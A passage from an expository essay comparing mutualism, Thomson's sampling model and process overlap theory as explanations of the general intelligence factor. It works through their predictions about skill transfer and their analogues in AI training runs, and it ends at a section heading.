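Mutualism's more distinctive prediction is that abilities should be only weakly correlated at first. According to van der Maas and colleagues, the psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable from the age of three. They consider the objection refuted, and the 2006 simulations offer one possible answer. With every coupling at 0.065, the correlations were fully established before average ability had started to rise. But according to the steady-state equation, couplings that strong would also raise adult correlations to 0.99. This simple version of the model cannot easily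 produce both an early g and realistic correlations among adults.

### Intelligence as a growing network of facts

The 2006 model does not specify what its abilities are. A later model, wired intelligence, replaces them with individual pieces of knowledge. Savi, Marsman and van der Maas introduced it with Gunter Maris in 2019 and describe it in *Evolving networks of human intelligence* (2021). Each person has their own network, and each point in it is a fact or procedure that the person has met and either mastered or not.

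Their example is a child learning to add. A memorized sum is an isolated point in the network, while sums that the child solves by the same procedure are linked. A mistaken procedure produces a linked group of sums that the child gets wrong. As the child learns, new points and links appear.

Under the central rule, two items can be linked only if both are mastered or both are not. A positive manifold follows from this rule. Suppose that two items are connected, directly or through other items, in a proportion p of people. In those people the items always match. In everyone else they match half the time by chance, if mastery and non-mastery are equally likely. The items therefore match in p + (1 − p)/2 of people, and the correlation between them is p. For example, if two items are connected in a third of people, they match in two thirds of people and correlate at 0.33. Making links more likely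 within a subject than between subjects produces group factors.

The 2006 model gives everyone the same couplings, but in wired intelligence the links can differ from person to person, so two people with the same total score may know different things and have organized them differently. This makes wired intelligence a more natural description of learning at school, particularly of how misunderstandings are connected.

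However, the rule about links comes close to assuming the result, because connected items that must match are bound to correlate. Savi and colleagues call the rule a strict assumption and expect people to resolve exceptions by rewiring their networks as they learn. They also acknowledge that the mathematics describes networks of a given size rather than how networks grow. A simulation that adds and removes items can't guarantee a positive manifold. They make a similar criticism of the 2006 model, in which the abilities grow but the couplings never change.

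### Can test scores tell mutualism from g?

When every coupling is 0.05, every correlation is 0.51. A one-factor model in which every test has a loading of 0.714 gives the same correlations, because 0.714 × 0.714 = 0.51. Spearman's tetrad differences are zero in both models. Van der Maas and colleagues state that, in general, equal couplings imply exactly the same pattern of scores as equal loadings. Testing more people would not help distinguish the models, because they predict the same results for any single round of testing.

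Because the mutualism model and the single-factor model of g are equivalent, a good fit for one is not evidence against the other. Savi and colleagues rightly add that the mechanisms behind two mathematically equivalent models may not be equally plausible, but judging plausibility takes evidence from outside the test scores.

Exact equivalence holds only in special cases. If the abilities formed a circle and each helped only its neighbours, for example, no factor model would be equivalent. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2019) identifies three predictions about partial correlations that differ between a one-factor model and a sparse network. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation that remains among people with the same scores on all the other tests.

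If one factor causes all the scores, holding the other tests fixed weakens the correlation between any two tests but does not remove it, because the other tests measure the factor imperfectly. With sixteen tests that all correlate at 0.51, every partial correlation would be about 0.06. In the sparse networks that psychologists fit to test scores, two tests without a direct link have a partial correlation of zero. Distinguishing 0.06 from zero takes a large sample but is possible in principle.

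Van der Maas and colleagues compared a network model of scores from a Wechsler battery with a model that had g at the top and with the publisher's own model of the test. The network fitted best. But they had dropped the links that were not statistically significant, so the same data helped choose the network and test it. The people were also tested only once, so the result cannot show that one ability made another grow. Longitudinal studies can test that more directly by checking whether people with a higher level of one ability later gain more in another.

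Mutualism and a common cause could both be at work. Tests with higher g loadings tend to have higher heritability, meaning that genetic differences account for more of the variation in their scores. In the 2006 simulations, equal couplings between abilities did not reproduce this pattern by themselves. It appeared once van der Maas and colleagues let the genetic influences on different resource limits correlate slightly, at 0.01 to 0.09. The latent-factor account proposes correlated limits, though correlations this weak would produce hardly any positive manifold without couplings.

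## Sampling: tests that draw on shared processes

Godfrey Thomson, Spearman's chief opponent, began his case against g with dice. In a simple version of his argument, each pupil in a class rolls a red, a blue and a green die. Test A adds up red and blue, test B adds up blue and green, and test C adds up red and green. Pupils who roll a high blue number tend to do well on both A and B, and across many pupils every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A factor analysis would find one general factor, on which each test has a loading of 0.71, even though no die counts towards all three tests.

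Sampling theory explains the positive manifold in the same way, with many small mental processes in place of the dice. The processes need not have a common cause or help each other grow.

### Thomson's bonds

Thomson called the small processes "bonds" and deliberately left open what they were. A bond might be an inherited feature of the brain, a piece of information or a habit of thought. In the simplest version of the model, each person has N bonds, whose strengths are independent of one another. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the strengths of the selected bonds.

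Suppose that test 1 uses a share p₁ of the bonds and test 2 uses a share p₂. Test 1 then uses p₁N bonds. Because the selections are random, a share p₂ of those bonds will, on average, also be in test 2, so the tests have p₁p₂N bonds in common. If each bond's strength has a variance of 1, the variance of a test score equals the number of bonds in the test. The covariance of two tests, which is the average product of their deviations from the mean, equals the number of bonds they share. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

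r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If there are 1,000 bonds and two tests each use 500 of them, the tests share 250 and correlate at 250/500 = 0.5. A test that uses 80 per cent of the bonds correlates at 0.4 with one that uses 20 per cent. Two tests that each use 5 per cent correlate at 0.05.

The formula has the same form as Spearman's r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, with √p in place of each loading, so the tetrad differences are zero here too. Thomson concluded that the laws of probability alone would produce the pattern Spearman had taken as a sign of general ability.

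The formula gives an average, and any particular selection of bonds will differ from it slightly. For two tests that each use exactly half the bonds, the typical difference from 0.5 is about 0.05 with 100 bonds and 0.005 with 10,000. Tredoux records that one of Thomson's models, with only 12 bonds, produced 1,078,110 correlations, and that Thomson reported that all of them were calculated by hand.

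Squaring Spearman's loadings gives the share of the bonds that each subject would use, which is 92 per cent for classics (loading 0.958) and 42 per cent for music (0.646). Classics seems unlikely to use 92 per cent of the whole mind, but the bonds could be a special pool within it, as Tredoux points out. If school subjects this different each use a large part of the same pool, however, the pool begins to look like a general ability.

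### Are the bonds only g in pieces?

Most psychologists came to prefer Spearman's theory, and the bonds model attracted little interest until 2009, when Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn proposed a contemporary version in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. They found that, on the existing data, it could compete with the g model on equal terms, both statistically and biologically. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) showed how to fit the model to test scores and estimate each person's mental capacity. In this model, people with more bonds have a greater capacity. Spearman had argued that the bonds model left no room for differences between people, apparently because he thought it gave everyone the same number of bonds, which it does not require.

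The 2013 paper also concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works. In the simple version of the sampling model, the sum of all of a person's bonds, G, plays the same statistical role as g. A test that uses a share p of the bonds correlates with G at √p, which is also its g loading. Among people with the same G, the correlation between two tests averages zero, as it does among people with the same g.

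Tredoux therefore argues that Thomson only restated Spearman. If a bond can contribute to any test, it is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has replaced one g with "a gaggle of little gs". Thomson attributed the correlations between tests to chance, but Tredoux objects that shared bonds produce correlations only if the bonds improve performance, which Thomson simply assumed. Thomson also assumed that tests differ in the share of bonds they use, which amounts to assuming their g loadings. Tredoux adds that the model describes thinking poorly, because hard problems often have steps that depend on earlier steps and must be coordinated, whereas independent bonds could all work at once.

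Thomson had heard a version of this criticism by 1949. He replied that he was saying not only that g had parts, but also that its causes were "an inextricable tangle". Tredoux's criticism holds for test scores, where the two models make the same predictions. But they differ on what a tutor could change. In Thomson's model, a tutor could strengthen a few bonds and leave the rest alone, whereas Spearman's g has no parts to strengthen separately.

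Researchers may be able to distinguish the models without training anyone. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of research notes, suggests looking at the geometry of the scores. If one factor determines people's expected scores on ten tests, those scores all lie along a single line in a ten-dimensional space. If there are more bonds than tests, the expected scores could lie anywhere. But Spearman also allowed for specific abilities, which would move people off the line too, so a researcher would have to measure these separately before using the geometry to distinguish the models.

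### Process overlap theory

Thomson's model leaves the bonds undefined, and because each test draws on them at random, it can't explain why verbal tests correlate more closely with each other than with spatial ones. In 2016 Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory to address both problems. It divides mental processes into two kinds. Executive processes control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind, filtering out distractions or switching between tasks, and most tests require some of them. Specific processes, such as mentally rotating an image, matter only for tests with a particular kind of content.

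Kovacs and Conway based this division on research into working memory. Repeating a list of words mostly requires storing them. Reading a series of sentences while remembering the last word of each also requires controlling attention, and performance on this task predicts reasoning ability better. Randall Engle and colleagues found in 1999 that working memory predicted reasoning even after they accounted for short-term storage, but short-term storage did not predict reasoning after they accounted for working memory.

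On this theory, verbal tests form a cluster because they share verbal processes as well as executive ones. Reasoning tests have the highest g loadings because they depend most on executive processes and least on specific ones.

The theory also changes how processes combine. Thomson added them up, so a person could make up for any weak bond with a strong one. Conway, Kovacs and their colleagues give a different rule in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. In a simplified form, for one question on a verbal test, it is

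P = σ(E − b₁) × σ(V − b₂)

P is the chance that a person answers correctly. E is the person's combined level on the executive processes the question requires, V is their combined level on the verbal processes it requires, and b₁ and b₂ are how demanding the question is in each respect. The S-shaped curve σ turns each difference into a probability. The full equation has one such term for every kind of process the question requires, and another parameter for how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers.

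Processes of the same kind add up within E or V, so a strong verbal process can compensate for a weak one. But the two probabilities multiply, so verbal strength cannot compensate for executive weakness. The table shows the chance of a correct answer when both difficulties are 0, a weak level is −2 and a strong level is +2.

| | Weak verbal processes | Strong verbal processes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak executive processes | 1% | 10% |
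| Strong executive processes | 10% | 78% |

Under the multiplying rule, a person with strong verbal and weak executive processes has a 10 per cent chance, compared with 50 per cent if the two levels were added. Going from weak to strong verbal processes raises that chance by 67 percentage points for someone with strong executive processes, but by only 9 for someone with weak ones.

This is what Kovacs and Conway mean by calling executive processes a bottleneck. The equation treats both kinds of process alike, so weak verbal processes are a bottleneck too, but only on verbal tests, while weak executive processes lower scores on almost every test. A language model can have a bottleneck of this kind. If it rarely gives an answer that the marking program can read, its knowledge of chemistry will hardly affect its score. This may have happened to the small model that scored below chance on GPQA.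 Some theories of how models learn also treat each task as a combination of many small skills.

The bottleneck would explain why tests correlate more closely among people of low ability. When executive processes are weak, differences in specific skills have little effect on scores, so scores on different tests rise and fall together. Specific skills, such as skill with words or shapes, affect scores more in people with strong executive processes.

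On this theory, no single process has to contribute to every test, just as no die counted in all three totals, so Kovacs and Conway call g a result and not a cause. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2022), in *Attention control and process overlap theory*, accept much of the theory but dispute this conclusion. They argue that if executive processes affect performance on all sorts of tests and make them correlate, it is reasonable to treat g as a cause. They also find it odd that Kovacs and Conway regard fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as a real ability and g as only an index, since both depend on executive processes and the two often correlate almost perfectly.

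A simulation by Conway and colleagues illustrates both sides of this dispute. They gave each of 1,000 simulated people 200 independent processes, of which 50 were executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 for reasoning. Each person took nine tests of 100 questions. A verbal or spatial question drew on about six executive processes and 14 specific to its domain, while a reasoning question drew on about 14 executive processes and six specific to reasoning. Although none of the simulated people had a general ability, the standard model with g at the top fitted the scores very well over 200 runs, and reasoning had the highest loading on g.

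The simulation is strong evidence that process overlap theory could produce the observed pattern. Conway and colleagues call it strong evidence for the theory itself, but the mutualism simulations could also produce a positive manifold. The simulation let every test draw on the same 50 executive processes, so a person's total across those 50 would act much like a general ability, for the same reason that G did in Thomson's model. Whether it is more than a total depends on whether real executive processes are as independent as the simulated ones.

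### The objections of Jensen and Eysenck

Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck rejected sampling theory, partly because some very narrow tests have high g loadings. By Thomson's formula, puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes, which had a loading of 0.94, would use 88 per cent of the bonds. Process overlap theory avoids this result because it ties a test's g loading to how heavily the test depends on executive processes, not to how many processes it uses. A narrow test can depend heavily on executive processes. As Burgoyne and colleagues describe it, someone solving a pattern puzzle has to keep several rules in mind and drop each idea that has failed.

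Jensen and Eysenck also pointed out that tests with no obvious content in common can correlate strongly, as vocabulary tests and pattern puzzles do. Process overlap theory predicts some correlation if both tests need attention, but a vocabulary test seems to need very little. Conway and colleagues suggest that executive processes also limit how well specific abilities, such as verbal ability, develop. This is plausible, but it explains the correlation by one ability helping another to grow, which is closer to mutualism than to two tests drawing on the same process during testing.

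Brain damage raises a different problem for sampling, because it often harms one ability, such as speech, and spares others. If every test drew on a random half of the bonds, losing any tenth of the bonds would remove about a tenth of those each test uses, and the damage would be general. In process overlap theory, damage to verbal processes should affect mainly verbal tests, while damage to executive processes should affect almost all tests. This removes the objection to sampling, but it is not evidence against g, because a theory with g and a separate verbal factor can explain a specific loss of speech equally well.

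Each of these answers depends on dropping Thomson's assumption that tests select processes at random. The drawback is that a theorist can then decide which processes a test uses after seeing how it correlates with other tests. According to Tredoux, Jensen already thought the bonds model was too vague to refute directly. Process overlap theory avoids this problem only if researchers can measure executive processes separately from the tests they are supposed to explain.

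### Measuring the executive processes

If g comes from several independent executive processes, each should account for its own part of g. This happened in the simulation by Conway and colleagues, where measures of inhibition (suppressing an automatic response), updating (replacing what one holds in memory) and shifting (switching between tasks) each explained about 16 per cent of the variance in g.

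Data from real people did not show the pattern. Conway and colleagues reanalysed three data sets, with 243, 234 and 945 participants. The last two probably share some participants. Updating predicted g in all three, with standardized coefficients of 0.53, 0.68 and 0.68, but inhibition and shifting made no significant contribution in any. They attribute this to the tasks, which they think mix several processes. For instance, an updating task also requires people to hold information in memory and to remove it.

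*Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations* (Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a more direct test with 228 adults aged 18 to 30. They took 18 short intelligence tests, which gave scores for reasoning, memory and clerical speed. They also did three reaction-time tasks. In one, they responded to an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, which takes selective attention. In another, they watched a long series of letters for a target, which takes sustained attention. The third measured how quickly they made simple choices. Each task had three levels of difficulty, so Troche and colleagues could separate the effect of added demand from basic reaction speed.

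All three measures correlated with g, at between 0.25 and 0.34 in size, but none explained any part of g that the others did not. What the three had in common explained about a quarter of it. Troche and colleagues then checked whether attention accounted for particular correlations between abilities. For each pair of abilities, they held the remaining one fixed and then added the reaction-time measures:

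| Abilities | Simple correlation | Holding the remaining ability fixed | Also holding both kinds of attention and decision speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and speed | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning and speed | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning and memory | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The last step hardly changed anything, which is a failure for process overlap theory, but the test was weak. Selective attention correlated at only 0.33 with reasoning and 0.26 with speed. Even without the earlier step, holding selective attention fixed would have lowered the correlation between reasoning and speed only from 0.59 to about 0.55. The tasks were too weakly related to the abilities to explain much of what the abilities share, whichever theory is right. Troche and colleagues say that rejecting the theory would be premature, and recommend a wider range of tasks that don't all depend on reaction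 times.

*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) used a broader set of tasks. It reanalysed the scores of 237 young adults, which De Simoni and von Bastian had collected before the training in a study of memory training. The data included four tests of fluid reasoning and four tasks each for inhibition, shifting and removing outdated items from memory. Every executive task had easier and harder conditions, and a statistical model separated each person's general speed from the extra time that the executive demand added.

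General speed in the inhibition and shifting tasks correlated most strongly with reasoning, at −0.36 (negative because speed was measured as time taken). The slowdown from removing items from memory correlated with reasoning at −0.22, and the slowdown from having to juggle two tasks at −0.16. The slowdown from the switch itself was unrelated to reasoning. The executive slowdowns that the researchers could measure were also unrelated to each other. Process overlap theory predicts this independence, but it doesn't predict such weak relationships with reasoning. The reasoning tests had time limits, which may have made speed look more important than it is.

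Inhibition could not count for or against the theory, because the factor meant to capture it had a reliability of only 0.20. This is a common problem with tasks that compare an easy condition with a hard one. If both conditions have the same variance and the same reliability, the reliability of the difference between them is

(reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation),

where the correlation is between the two conditions. Burgoyne and colleagues give typical values of 0.90 for the reliability and 0.80 for the correlation, which make the reliability of the difference 0.50. If the reliability of each condition fell to 0.80, the difference would contain nothing but error.

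Burgoyne and colleagues used attention tasks that don't rely on differences in reaction time. Some tasks adjusted the time allowed for a response until each person reached a set level of accuracy. They tested 399 people on attention control, working memory, fluid reasoning and the ability to tell sounds apart. Attention control had a loading of 0.98 on the general factor, compared with 0.72 to 0.81 for the other three. After they accounted for attention control, the correlation between reasoning and telling sounds apart fell from 0.58 to −0.13, which was not significantly different from zero. Attention control may also explain the link Spearman found between schoolwork and telling pitches apart.

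The correlation between working memory and reasoning fell less, from 0.70 to 0.37. The correlation between working memory and telling sounds apart went from 0.38 to −0.48. Burgoyne and colleagues cannot explain this reversal, and it is a reason for caution about the model. Their battery also had no tests of vocabulary or knowledge, whose high g loadings attention is least likely to account for.

These results fit the idea that attention limits performance on many kinds of test, but they are at least as consistent with a single general ability as with a set of independent processes. Burgoyne and colleagues treat attention control as one broad ability that supports both holding on to information and letting go of it. *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* (Lee and Engle, 2026) likewise presents it as the mechanism underlying cognitive abilities. Frischkorn and von Bastian object to measuring attention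 control by overall accuracy, because accuracy depends on basic processes as well as executive ones.

Whenever several executive tasks turn out to measure one thing, a defender of process overlap theory can make the same objection, that each task may have used a mixture of the same independent processes. Frischkorn and von Bastian acknowledge that this objection could defend the theory against their own results and almost any study that finds strong correlations between tasks. They argue that the theory will remain difficult to test until psychologists agree on a way to isolate a single process.

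## Where the three accounts make different predictions about training

Test scores can correlate at about 0.5 under all three theories, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which one is right. The theories make different predictions when someone trains only one skill. In the mutualism example, with sixteen abilities and couplings of 0.05, an untrained skill gains a sixth as much as the trained one. In the sampling account, it gains half as much if each test draws on half of the bonds. In the latent-factor account with equal loadings, it gains just as much if training raises the shared factor, and nothing if training raises only the part specific to the trained skill.

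### Training under a common cause

In the latent-factor account, lessons that raise only a subject's specific part change no other score. Most training would probably raise g as well. The gain on an untrained test is then

gain = e × λ,

where e is how much the training raises g and λ is the loading of the untrained test. Suppose that training in mathematics raises g by 0.4 and training in history raises it by 0.2:

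| Training | Gain in physics (loading 0.9) | Gain in music (loading 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| History | 0.18 | 0.10 |

These four numbers are part of a transfer matrix, a table of the gain in each tested domain after training in each source domain. Physics gains 1.8 times as much as music whichever subject the learner studies, so the products of the two diagonals, 0.36 × 0.10 and 0.20 × 0.18, are equal. Checking for this equality is Spearman's tetrad test, applied to gains instead of correlations. The test has to leave out the gain in a subject from its own lessons, because those lessons also raise the part of the ability specific to that subject.

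Training that lowered g would lower every other score. Training that helps some domains and harms others therefore counts against a single cause, unless defenders of g named a group factor in advance that explains the exceptions. The test also needs benchmarks that leave room for improvement. If a model already scores 97 per cent, the limited room to improve could produce nonzero tetrad differences even if the theory were true.

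### Training when abilities help each other

In the mutualism example, each ability settles at (K + 0.2S)/1.05, where K is its own resource limit and S is the sum of all sixteen limits. If training raises one limit by 1, S also rises by 1, so the trained ability gains 1.2/1.05 = 1.14 and each of the others gains 0.2/1.05 = 0.19.

A gain of 0.19 is easy to miss, since it is only 0.28 of the standard deviation between people. But the fifteen untrained abilities together gain 2.86, two and a half times as much as the trained one. A researcher who tested only one or two untrained abilities would greatly underestimate the total effect.

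Only 0.06 of the 0.19 comes directly from the trained ability. The rest comes through the other fourteen, which have also improved and contribute in turn. These indirect effects take time, so untrained abilities should lag behind the trained one, whereas a rise in g raises all abilities at once. With equal couplings, every untrained ability gains the same amount and the tetrads vanish here too, so the lag helps distinguish the two accounts.

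For unequal couplings, van der Maas and colleagues give the general solution

x = (I − M)⁻¹K,

where M is the table of couplings and I is a table with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each entry of the inverse, (I − M)⁻¹, is the effect of raising one ability's limit by 1 on the final level of another. Take a mind with two abilities, in which vocabulary helps reasoning with a coupling of 0.3 and reasoning helps vocabulary with a coupling of 0.1. Raising the limit for vocabulary by 1 raises reasoning by 0.31, but raising the limit for reasoning by 1 raises vocabulary by only 0.10. If a coupling is negative, training one ability can lower the other, so one source can help some domains and harm others.

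These gains last only if the training raises a resource limit, because the final levels depend only on the limits and the couplings. If cramming pushed an ability above its ceiling, the gain would wear off, along with its benefits for other abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues warn that training working memory or processing speed may not raise general intelligence, even though both correlate highly with g. They compare this to clearing a murky lake, where removing most of the fish sometimes works better than reducing the fertilizer that probably caused the problem.

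### Training when tests share processes

Suppose there are 100 bonds, and tests A and B each use a random 50 of them, so they share 25 on average. Strengthening all of A's bonds by 1 raises the score on A by 50 and the score on B by about 25. But lessons might strengthen only the 25 bonds that B does not use, which would leave the score on B unchanged, or only the shared 25, which would raise both scores by 25.

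Suppose a broad test uses 80 bonds and a narrow test uses 20, with 16 in common. Strengthening every bond the broad test uses gives the narrow test 16 of the 20 points it could gain. Strengthening every bond the narrow test uses gives the broad test only 16 of a possible 80. Training on the broad test therefore gives the narrow test a larger share of its possible gain than the reverse.

This assumes that training covers the whole of the broad skill, which takes four times as much work. If a tutor can add only 20 points of improvement, spreading them over the broad test's 80 bonds raises the narrow test by 4, or 0.9 standard deviations. Concentrating them on the narrow test's 20 bonds raises the broad test by 16, or 1.8 standard deviations. Researchers who compare broad and narrow training therefore need to state how much training each involved.

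Neural networks have a close counterpart to shared bonds. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) derives the effect of one small training step on material A on the model's loss on material B:

change in loss on B ≈ −η(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …)

Here η (eta) is the size of the step, and a₁ and b₁ are how quickly the losses on A and B would rise if the model's first weight increased. The sum is large and positive when learning A and learning B require similar changes to the same weights. It is the same whether the model trains on A or B, just as the broad and narrow tests share the same 16 bonds whichever test comes first.

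The sum can also be negative, in which case training on A makes the model worse at B. This can't happen in Thomson's model, where strengthening a bond never lowers a score. The formula is reliable only for small steps. Over a whole training run the a's and b's change, so transfer between two domains may not stay equal in both directions.

Process overlap theory also predicts that training a shared bottleneck will help most in domains where the learner already has the specific skills, because weakness in those skills lowers scores too.

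### From people to AI models

Applying these predictions to AI requires a counterpart for each term:

| In people | In AI |
|---|---|
| Person | Model |
| Development | Training run |
| Mental process or bond | Learned component, such as a group of weights that does one job |
| Resource limit | Data and model capacity available for a domain |
| Coupling | Help from one domain to another |

Treating a model as a person has precedents. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does so with 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and Kearns also compares finished models. But no published study appears to have fitted any of the three theories to the checkpoints of a training run, so the mapping as a whole is a new and untested analogy.

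Suitable data are becoming available. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open language model, gives scores for 54 checkpoints from one pretraining run. Scores improved on all the benchmarks, but the rates of improvement diverged as training went on. However, a single run is a sample of one, and some benchmarks had only 50 questions, so one answer changed the score by two percentage points.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) is the closest attempt to fit a mutualism-like equation. In its equations, the rate at which each benchmark score changes depends on the other scores. But the equations describe change from smaller to larger models, not change during training. Model size could be a common cause of all the scores, so the equations cannot show that one ability helps another. Amin fitted them to only eight models, with four to six terms in each equation, which leaves a lot of room for fitting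 noise. They did predict the scores of three models from another family with an average error of 5.6 per cent, about half that of the best simple curve.

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring couplings during training. It trained 160-million-parameter models on mixtures of text and estimated how far training on each kind of text lowered the loss on every other kind. Its equations accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in loss on average. But these estimates relate training data to loss, whereas a coupling relates the level of one ability to the growth of another. All three theories allow training data in one domain to improve performance in another. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimated similar effects by comparing 52 finished models. It also estimated how pairs of training domains reinforce each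 other, but assumed that this reinforcement was the same in both directions.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks learning modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Several internal representations competed during training and only a few survived. Simple equations inspired by ecology described this competition well. However, the representations were rival ways of doing one task, not different abilities.

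The mapping is weakest for resource limits. In the mutualism model every ability has its own limit, but a neural network learns all its skills with the same weights. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, skills compete for a shared pool of learning. Leaving out wasted effort, the share that goes to skill i is

pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …),

where p is how common a skill is in the training data and u is how much of it remains to be learned. Suppose one skill makes up 90 per cent of the data and another 10 per cent. The rarer skill gets a tenth of the learning at first. Once the model has fully learned the common skill, the rarer one gets all of it and improves ten times as fast. In a series of checkpoints it would look as though the common skill had helped the rarer one, although they had only competed. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024)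 likewise describes skills that a network learns one after another with almost no interaction. The order in which skills appear is therefore weak evidence of coupling unless researchers also change what the model learns first.

What should count as one ability is also unclear. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) estimated which skills help a model learn others. When they divided a set of instructions by type, they found 97.4 per cent of the possible links between skills. When they divided legal texts by source, they found only 3.9 per cent. For broad categories of task, the figure was 42.7 per cent. The data sets also differed, but whether skills appear to help each other may depend partly on how researchers divide them.

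### Factor strength and the loss of a skill

The theories also differ on how the general factor should change during development. When van der Maas and colleagues simulated a population with correlated limits and no couplings, the factor only strengthened. With uncorrelated limits and couplings of 0.05, it strengthened and then weakened, but with couplings of 0.065 it levelled off early. Sampling theory suggests a decline. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1938 that young children use a small set of processes for many tasks, while older children also have specialized ones.

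This evidence would be hard to interpret in people or models. A defender of g could say that g is fixed from birth, and mutualism allows several patterns depending on the couplings between abilities. Testing the prediction in AI would also take many training runs, because researchers would need to compare different models at the same stage of training.

The three accounts differ more sharply on the effects of removing a skill. In the bonds account, if researchers removed all 50 of test A's bonds, test B would immediately lose about 25 bonds. In the latent-factor account, removing a skill's specific part would leave everything else intact. Mutualism also predicts no immediate loss elsewhere, because the other abilities have already grown. But if development continued without the missing ability, the other fifteen would settle at 3/(1 − 14 × 0.05) = 10 instead of 12. A finished model's weights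 stay fixed, so this decline could appear only if researchers trained it further.

Even that decline is uncertain. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that short-term memory is essential when a person first learns a skill but may no longer matter once the skill is automatic. If so, a mature ability could persist after the loss of another ability that helped it develop.

The table gives the predictions of each theory in its simple form, with exceptions where neural networks are likely to differ.

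| | Latent factor | Mutualism | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | None if training raises only a specific part; otherwise the effect on g times the target's loading | Reaches other abilities directly and through intermediaries, after a delay | Follows the overlap in processes, without delay |
| Asymmetry | Possible, but the relative gains of untrained domains are the same for every source | Possible between any two abilities | A broad source helps a narrow target more, if training covers all of the source |
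| Interference | All other domains get worse together | Some abilities get worse, where couplings are negative | None in Thomson's model; possible in a network if two domains need opposite changes to the same weights |
| Order of appearance | Skills that need less g appear first | Learning a helpful skill first speeds up the skills it helps | A skill appears once its processes are in place, so skills that share most of them appear close together |
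| Change in factor strength | Rises, or stays level if g is fixed | Rises, then falls or levels off | Falls as specialized processes develop |
| Removal of one skill | No effect on others unless g also falls | No immediate effect; others may decline if training continues | Skills that share its processes get worse at once |

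## Evidence from children and learners

If abilities start out separate and become correlated because they help one another, g should be weak in small children and strengthen as they grow. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, looked for this pattern in the test scores of 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. Gignac measured the strength of g as the share of the variance in total scores that the general factor accounts for. This share rose only weakly between ages 2.5 and about 10.

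Much of that rise, and perhaps all of it, came from differences in the tests rather than changes in the children. The number of subtests differed between age groups, and g accounts for more of the variance in the total score when there are more subtests, because the parts specific to each subtest tend to cancel out. If every subtest has a loading of 0.7, g accounts for 79 per cent of the variance in the total of four subtests and 91 per cent in the total of ten. The average loading doesn't depend on the number of subtests in this way, and it showed little or no rise.

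This flat line counts against any version of mutualism in which abilities are still nearly uncorrelated at age three. Stronger couplings could establish the correlations earlier, but in the simple model they would also make each adult almost equally good at everything. The other accounts don't predict a flat line either, at least in the forms described so far. Sampling predicts that g weakens if children develop more specialized processes as they grow. In the simulated population with correlated limits and no couplings, g strengthened. A g that is fixed from early childhood fits the result best. But Gignac compared different people at each age, and notes that the study has important limitations.

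Following the same people over time can produce a different result, at least in old age. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* (2025) reports that people's abilities became more closely correlated between the ages of 70 and 82, at a rate closely linked to the group's overall decline. Process overlap theory predicts this, because weak executive processes lower scores on almost every test, but general deterioration of the brain would have the same effect.

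### Vocabulary and reasoning in adolescents

A more direct test of mutualism is whether people who are good at one thing later improve more at another. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 two tests from a Wechsler battery. Participants defined words in one test and chose the piece that completed a pattern in the other, called matrix reasoning. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took the tests again.

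The researchers modelled each person's gain as

gain in reasoning = β × (first reasoning score) + γ × (first vocabulary score),

with a matching equation for vocabulary. The coupling, γ, is the part that matters for mutualism. The other coefficient, β, allows for people with high scores to gain less than people with low ones. Kievit and colleagues then compared three models of how the scores changed. One of them represents the psychologist Raymond Cattell's investment theory, which holds that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, but not the reverse.

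| Model | Source of change | Misfit (χ²) | Misfit expected by chance if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| g factor | Both scores reflect one g, which changes | 30.1 | About 3 |
| Investment | Reasoning speeds the growth of vocabulary | 26.3 | About 3 |
| Mutualism | Each speeds the growth of the other | 0.1 | About 2 |

The mutualism model fitted the data far better than its rivals, even after a penalty for its extra coefficient. Among people with the same first reasoning score, those one standard deviation higher in vocabulary gained 0.20 standard deviations more in reasoning. The corresponding effect of reasoning on vocabulary gains was 0.14. Both effects are small, accounting for 4 per cent of the differences in reasoning gains and 2 per cent of those in vocabulary gains.

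The participants were also old enough to have little growth left. Their average reasoning score rose from 29.0 to 29.6, and their vocabulary score from 58.6 to 59.0. Kievit and colleagues acknowledge that a g based on only two tests is crude. They think it most likely that children differ in general ability from an early age and that mutualism then amplifies the differences, and they don't present their result as a refutation of g.

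### Regression to the mean

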